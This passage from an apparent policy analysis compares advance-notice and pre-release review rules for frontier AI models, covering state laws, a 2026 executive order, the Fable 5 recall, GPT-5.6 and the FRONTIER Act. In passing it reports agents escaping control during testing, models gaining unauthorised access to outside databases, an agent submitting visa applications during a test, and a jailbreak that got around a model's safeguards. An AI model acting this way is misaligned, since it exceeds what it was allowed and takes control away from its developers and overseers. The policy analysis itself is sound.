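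Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, was stricter than the law the state enacted. It would have forbidden large developers to use a frontier model, even internally, or deploy it if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. But developers would have judged the risk themselves, and their reports would still have been due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, with no minimum number of days' notice.

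A draft federal bill that would suspend state laws on model development for three years uses much the same timing. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft would also require employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor.

### A complaint about a release, and a lawsuit about testing

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without following its own safety framework. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

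If the Midas Project was right, the case shows that a framework can work as a rule the company writes for itself. An agency with advance notice might have raised the same objection before the release, when OpenAI could have changed its plans more easily. Under SB 53, outsiders were left to compare the release with the framework afterwards.

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two older statutes, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which covers public nuisances (interference with rights that a community shares). It doesn't cite SB 53, although a breach of another law can support a claim of unlawful business practices.

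The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misleading the public about its precautions and failing to follow its own internal policies. It doesn't allege that OpenAI missed an SB 53 deadline or released a model without the required report. The dispute over information concerns what happened after the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

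According to the complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27. Many of these incidents may have been too minor to meet SB 53's definition. But if the state learned of them only through an investigation, its reporting rules were giving it a very incomplete picture of internal testing.

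The complaint also bears on when a reporting deadline should start. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. California's 15 days run from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. Illinois starts its 72 hours when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a developer to delay reporting by not drawing the obvious conclusion, but the deadline still doesn't start if nobody is looking at the evidence.

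OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Courts can count violations in other ways, and the suit also seeks profits and restitution. For a company of OpenAI's size, the more serious threat is probably a court order to change how it tests its models.

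### What the laws can teach legislators

SB 53's timing makes more sense if its main purpose is to gather evidence for future laws. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law on this basis. They describe an evidence dilemma in which AI changes so quickly that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious harm. A report published on release day can help legislators write later laws, even if it gives a hospital no immediate help.

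Their argument against stricter rules now is that companies have much of the relevant expertise and officials don't yet know which safety practices work. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2025 might have required the wrong ones by 2026. This is a good reason to let companies design their own tests, but a weaker reason to let them publish the results on the last possible day, because officials can set a 30-day deadline without knowing which tests are best. Delay has drawbacks too, but the evidence dilemma is mostly about what a rule should require companies to do.

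The Carnegie report argues that disclosure alone is not enough. Since SB 53 passed, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and the report predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also predicts that many governments will want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow its deployment, which SB 53 can't give them.

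The "verify" half of the approach requires people who can do it. Michael Chen, who contributed to the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Two other contributors have joined companies the law covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who was on the advisory group, went to OpenAI.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Under SB 53, it must consider, among other things, whether companies can work out before training begins that the law will apply to them. The department could propose a lower compute threshold that would cover the original Tarn 3, but it isn't required to review when the report is due.

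## The US government's 30-day preview: Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Since June 2026 the US government has invited developers to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets them. Unlike the state laws, which give officials a report on release day, this system gives them time to test the model itself. Participation is formally voluntary, but while agencies were still designing the system, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model it had already released and got OpenAI to postpone a public launch.

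### A classified test and a window of up to 30 days

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a test and a framework.

The test is a classified benchmark of how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

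Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

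The order applies to models above a capability threshold, regardless of training compute. Tarn 3 in its original size is too small for the state laws, but its ability to break into hospital software could make it a covered model under the order. But Tarn hasn't noticed this ability, and the NSA can't test the model unless Tarn offers it. The order doesn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking.

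The 30 days end when the partners get access. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that many press reports wrongly described a 30-day review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts, so a model could in principle stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely.

Thirty days is also a maximum. Tarn could offer the government a single weekend and still be within the order's terms. An earlier draft, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May but rejected hours beforehand, allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR, a lobbying firm. If Tarn gave the government the full window before its partner preview on 3 May, and the agency again needed 13 days to find the danger to hospitals, the three versions would work out as follows:

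| Window | Access begins | State of Tarn 3 | Agency finds the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 19 April | In internal use for five weeks | 2 May, one day before the preview |
| 30 days | 3 April | In internal use for nearly three weeks | 16 April, 17 days before the preview |
| 90 days | 2 February | On its second day of pre-training | 14 March, if testing starts when training ends on 1 March |

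The 90-day window allows less time for testing than its length suggests, because the model isn't finished for the first four weeks. Even the 14-day window leaves a month before general access on 1 June, but only because Tarn chose to hold a preview.

Before the order, the government had some access to new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, their major new models before and after public release. The agreements didn't cover every leading developer and didn't provide for publishing the test results.

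### Claude Fable 5: notice, silence and a recall

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic had been giving selected organisations early access since April, starting with Claude Mythos Preview.

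Anthropic had notified US officials of Fable 5's release date several times and they hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government had also helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, alongside Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

But relations were already poor. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models. It was also in a dispute with the administration over Glasswing, which *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs partly from Washington Post reporting. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having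 ties to China. The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

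According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June to take both models down within 90 minutes, citing an unspecified national security threat. But an official told Politico that officials had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem (Tom's Hardware).

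At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that were already known. It argued that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models but wanted a statutory process with clear rules.

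Later tests supported Anthropic's view of the jailbreak. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom it had shared Amazon's report, also thought the government's response to the report was disproportionate.

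The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

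The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to:

- give the government early access to its most significant new models and their safeguards before broad release
- report serious jailbreaks quickly
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a shared industry standard

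The first promise amounts to advance notice, although Anthropic didn't specify a number of days.

### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. A source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

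OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete attack on its own.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT‑5.6 for 26 June but instead gave the model to about 20 companies that day. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company told the government which partners were participating. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. The difference matters because Axios' account means OpenAI needed the government's consent, rather than just notifying it of the customers.

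CAISI ran more tests over the next two weeks, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the green light, and general access opened on 9 July. A White House official objected to that phrase, saying in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But OpenAI itself had said it received a green light, according to Fortune (2026), and Altman said the company had made many changes during its talks with officials.

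The launch closely followed the order's sequence, even though the framework didn't exist yet. The government had the model for about 30 days, then selected partners had it for 13 days, and then the public got it. OpenAI accepted this as a short-term step but didn't want it to become the "long-term default", because the delay kept the model from users and from people defending computer systems.

### The August framework

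The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but didn't publish it. Under the order, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the framework is not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies.

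Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies review the model, and no single office is in charge.

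At the meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This should make the tests more accurate, since late training and safeguards can change what a model will do. But it also leaves a company that learns of a serious problem less time to fix it before the planned launch.

The White House's review exempts open-weight models entirely, although the EU's legislators thought early notice was especially important for them. This may be partly because many of the best ones are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that a system built on voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3. His point holds for Chinese developers, but it doesn't explain why an American company about to publish its weights should be exempt.

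Companies have continued to release models in a sequence like the order's. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it. On 1 September Anthropic opened Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Outsiders can't check whether either release followed the framework, which was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it on 13 October.

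### The Super Intelligence Force

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called it "morally binding". He then appointed four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, with Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton as chair.

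The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

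Its first demand concerned incidents. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, the four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The government could then learn of events like those of the summer much sooner, but a company whose tests went smoothly would have nothing to report before a release.

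### Can a company follow a secret threshold?

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The practical complaint is that a company can't plan around criteria it doesn't know. Most of its engineers lack security clearances, so the people training a model may not know whether the government will want to review it.

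The order offers a partial answer because developers can ask officials. This works for OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk to officials regularly, but is less useful to companies that weren't at the August meeting. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), people in the industry worry that such companies won't opt in because they know too little about the process. Stan (2026) makes a similar point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* about open-source developers, whom officials largely left out of the preview.

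Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. Hiding the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and who gets access, is much harder to justify. The White House has said only that unclassified information doesn't have to be broadcast to everyone.

Neither episode in June tested the threshold, because agencies hadn't set it yet. A published threshold probably wouldn't have helped Anthropic much. Both sides agreed that the model underneath Fable 5 was dangerous without safeguards. They disagreed about how serious a flaw in the safeguards had to be before the company should withdraw the model, and no public rule, including the order, set that standard.

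Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The government could reject this scale, since Anthropic has an obvious interest in making recalls hard to justify, but it would then need to publish its own.

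### Notice or approval?

Critics on the left and right call the system de facto licensing. Conner makes this argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses almost the same words. Defenders point to the order's clause against licensing and the White House's statement that companies decide for themselves.

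The clause protects companies less than it seems to, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days after the order, so the requirement did not contradict the order's text.

It is unclear whether export control law reaches that far. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress didn't write those laws for publicly available AI systems that people use over the internet. The letter may also raise a free speech problem, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

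For Fable 5, the system changed from notice to approval in three days. Anthropic gave notice, heard no objection and released the model, as it would under an ordinary notice rule. From 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that truly dangerous models may need government oversight, but calls this licence requirement arbitrary because it came after the release and didn't rest on any formal test or agreed threshold.

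The case also shows why a notice rule should name one recipient. Anthropic had dealt with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies, but it couldn't take their silence to mean that none would object later. The August framework again spreads the review across several agencies.

GPT-5.6 is a less clear-cut case. No licence requirement applied, and OpenAI could legally have launched it on 26 June as planned. But a rival had just lost its best products for two weeks. After the Fable 5 controls, one person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." The official who denied giving permission was probably right about the law, but OpenAI behaved much as it would have under an approval rule.

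Conner objects that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. He doesn't oppose government power over releases as such, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review, and sees early attempts at this in two recent bills.

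### What 30 days can achieve

Supporters of the preview mainly argue that it gives people time to repair important systems before attackers get the same tools. In *Scoop* (2026), an administration official told Axios that Anthropic's models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. Section 2 of the order also creates a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

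The Fable 5 case gives this argument little support. The controls ended after Anthropic improved its safeguards and made its commitments, and Anthropic's account of the settlement doesn't mention whether the government had finished hardening any systems. Testing before launch didn't prevent the crisis either. Officials had worked with Anthropic on the safeguards for weeks, but the jailbreak that alarmed them came from Amazon two days after release. Testers might have caught it in a longer preview, but thousands of customers will always try things that a small group of testers doesn't, so the government also needs a fair way to act on what it learns after release.

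GPT-5.6 is better evidence that a review can be useful, since Altman says OpenAI made many changes during the talks. It's hard to know which of those changes it would have made anyway.

Project Glasswing is probably the best example of defenders getting time to prepare. Its first partners, mostly American technology and financial companies, could use Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws in software they maintained from 7 April, 63 days before Fable 5 came out. That was more than twice as long as the government's window. Under the order, such companies would usually get a model only after the government's 30 days. The need to patch is therefore a stronger argument for a long partner stage than for a long government-only period, unless agencies pass on flaws as they find them.

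They may struggle to do that. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helped set up the tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

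The Brennan Center also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if the two sides still disagree. The order doesn't provide for an extension. If officials were still testing Tarn 3 on 3 May, Tarn could go ahead with its preview, but after what happened to Fable 5, its executives would probably call them first.

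## Federal reporting rules withdrawn and proposed, 2023 to 2026

For about a year, until January 2025, the US government required AI developers to tell it about planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Congress has not replaced that requirement. The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to publish a report by release day, as the state laws do, but would also let the government stop a model in an emergency. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory government test before release, but the results could not block the release.

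### The 2023 order and the quarterly rule

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 FLOP. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests.

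In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it each quarter if they had carried out such a training run or planned one within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the Bureau's questions. The Bureau expected no more than 15 companies to report.

Under that rule, the government would have plenty of warning about the larger version of Tarn 3, at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP. Tarn settles on the model's size in December 2026, so its first notice would be due on 15 January 2027, 17 days before training starts and four and a half months before general access. The government would get test results later. The next notice would be due on 15 April, and if the Bureau sent its questions that day, Tarn could wait until 15 May to answer. An agency that needed 13 days to review the file would then find the danger to hospitals on 28 May, four days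 before general access. The agency couldn't delay the release, because the rule only required information.

The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel reports, especially of safety test results, and the Bureau ran a pilot survey that year. The answers were confidential, so the public never learned much about what companies reported. Outside estimates suggest that the largest models released while the order was in force, such as Google's Gemini Ultra, used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so companies probably had to report mostly on their plans.

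Republican critics argued that Biden was stretching a law meant for wartime production. Supporters replied that the Act explicitly allows the government to survey industries and that the Bureau had long used it that way. No court settled the question. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the quarterly rule.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a broader draft from June. The draft would have suspended state AI laws for three years and put existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The July bill drops the three-year limit but applies to a narrower set of state laws. It also leaves out the draft's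 rule on notice of layoffs.

The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the heavier duties depend on revenue and spending over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, annual audit, summaries of internal-use risks |
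| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

The bill's spending test covers companies that the revenue test in California's SB 53 does not. A start-up with $400 million in annual revenue cannot be fined under SB 53, but the bill would treat it as a large developer if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. This limit is odd because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to account for more efficient training, which lets developers build dangerous models with less compute. Tarn 3 in its original size would stay outside the law however dangerous it turned out to be. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight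 of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill should cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leave start-ups alone. That is a good reason to set a high threshold, but not to require a new law to lower one that turns out to be too high.

The bill is clearer about updates than California's law. It defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a company deploys a model that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model, and releasing its weights. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write detailed criteria, so Tarn couldn't rely on a lenient policy of its own. Tarn would probably have to file a new report when it published the weights in September and another when it linked Tarn 3 to laboratory equipment in October.

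The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes help with cyber weapons that people can't get elsewhere, so Tarn would be more likely to have to assess the danger to hospitals even if a criminal had to direct the attack.

### Where the bill gives the government lead time

A developer would have to publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The bill sets the same deadline as the states and likewise exempts access mainly for evaluation. The Under Secretary would get an unredacted copy, which California doesn't receive, but not necessarily before the public gets its version.

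One exception covers confidential deployments. If Tarn's partners had to keep the May preview secret for security reasons, Tarn could delay publishing its report until general access, as long as it sent the report to the Under Secretary by 3 May. The government would then have the report 29 days before the public.

Other parts of the bill could give earlier warning. As in California, large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months, though it might not arrive before a release.

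The outside verifiers are more promising. A very large developer would have to give its verifier access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including records of internal use. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it decided that new capabilities had made its earlier conclusions wrong, it would have to tell both within seven days. Suppose Tarn is very large and its verifier discovers on 28 March that Tarn 3 can break into hospital software. The Under Secretary would hear by 4 April, 29 days before the preview.

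But the verifier has to find the problem first, and the bill doesn't require it to examine each model before release. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, but would need to know that a release was coming.

Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The bill counts any loss of control of a model as such an incident, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided was below their threshold. Fines would run up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a new violation.

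### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so an order could come before release. An order could also be partial, for example blocking public access to Tarn 3 while still allowing its preview partners to use it.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger were too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could ask for a hearing at which the government would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could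 lead to prison.

This would have given Anthropic a much clearer process than it got in June. The order would have had to describe the danger and what would end the restriction. Amazon's jailbreak might well not have qualified, since the flaws it exposed were minor and already known. But courts couldn't have reviewed a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the government could have imposed and lifted them without having to defend them before a judge.

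The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to get around the limit by giving a different reason, such as the nationality of the model's users.

The larger problem is that the Secretary could stop Tarn 3 before release but might not learn about it until release day. A 30-day notice rule would make the emergency power much more useful, even if it gave the government no further right to refuse a release.

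### Replacing the state laws

The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a court might have to decide whether "new" covers obligations that already exist. States could still enforce general laws, so a suit like California's against OpenAI would probably survive. State attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue over violations.

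Many safety groups want Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argues instead that a federal framework will help only if it replaces a costly and confusing patchwork of state rules. The three state laws are similar enough that they are less of a burden today than the paper suggests, though more states could pass their own.

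The more immediate risk is a gap between state and federal rules. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the limits on state laws would apply at once. The Under Secretary would have until 30 June to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and companies wouldn't need frameworks or audits until 2028. For up to six months, a company that lost control of a model might have nobody to report the incident to. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state requirement in force until its federal replacement was working.

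Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act who calls the bill "not perfect", wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. He pushed for a committee session on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still not law in early December, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

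### OpenAI's test with a deadline

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed the order creating the voluntary preview. The paper proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, but would have to publish the findings and its response to them.

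CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it didn't finish in time, for whatever reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the deadline is 30 days and Tarn submits Tarn 3 on 2 May. If CAISI starts immediately, it finds the danger to hospitals on 15 May, and Tarn has 17 days to fix its safeguards or explain why it won't. If CAISI is busy with other companies' models and can't start until 25 May, the deadline passes on 1 June, Tarn opens general access, and CAISI finds the danger on 7 June.

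*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary by Khan (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, has the same title as the OpenAI plan it criticizes. Khan argues that the plan's central flaw is that its requirement is weakest when CAISI is most overloaded. Khan also argues that publishing a warning doesn't prevent the release it warns against, and that legal liability can't undo a catastrophe.

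OpenAI responds that no single institution should be the gatekeeper and that companies need to be able to release models in stages. Khan accepts that there is a legitimate case against letting one government censor stand between a company and its customers, but suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With a 14-day extension, CAISI would find Tarn's problem eight days before general access. The extension would have to be short and available only once, or an understaffed agency could block a model by never finishing.

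Funding matters as much as the deadline. Khan estimates that the June draft of the Great American AI Act implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects hiring experts to be harder than paying for the computing. She thinks government testers might be quicker to set up than the private assessors OpenAI also wants, because there are only about five leading developers to cover. In June, a House committee approved a separate bill that would give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

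OpenAI's test is still only a proposal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face attack, again calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment. According to Khan, Anthropic went further eight days after OpenAI's first paper, proposing a system modelled on aviation safety in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail tests.

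### Proposals with stronger powers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to requiring approval before release. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over whatever the department needed, possibly including code and weights. A company that didn't comply would be barred from deploying its model, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the model anyway. But the model wouldn't have to pass the tests. The department could delay a release by asking for more material, but it would have no clear power to stop a company that had answered every request, even if the model had performed terribly.

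Critics can fairly object that sending weights to the government gives thieves another target, though the department's laboratories have long experience guarding nuclear weapons secrets. The bill had not become law by December 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

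*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies. The paper is not a bill and names no author or congressional sponsor. Under its proposal, government agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level, similar to the safety levels for biological laboratories. The examiners would check those safeguards during model development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would also need independent testing before deployment.

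Embedded examiners would see Tarn 3 during training and internal use, so they wouldn't have to wait for a notice. But they might come to depend on the company's staff for information and grow reluctant to challenge them. This is a familiar worry in bank supervision, one of the paper's models. The paper leaves open whether an examiner who found the danger to hospitals could stop the release.

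## OpenAI's board and what it was told before releases

A company's own directors can know as little about a release as regulators do. Former OpenAI directors say they learned of ChatGPT from Twitter and got incomplete or wrong information about safety reviews of GPT-4. Since October 2025, OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general have guaranteed a committee of directors the power to stop a release. But neither agreement requires a set number of days' notice to the committee or the states before a release.

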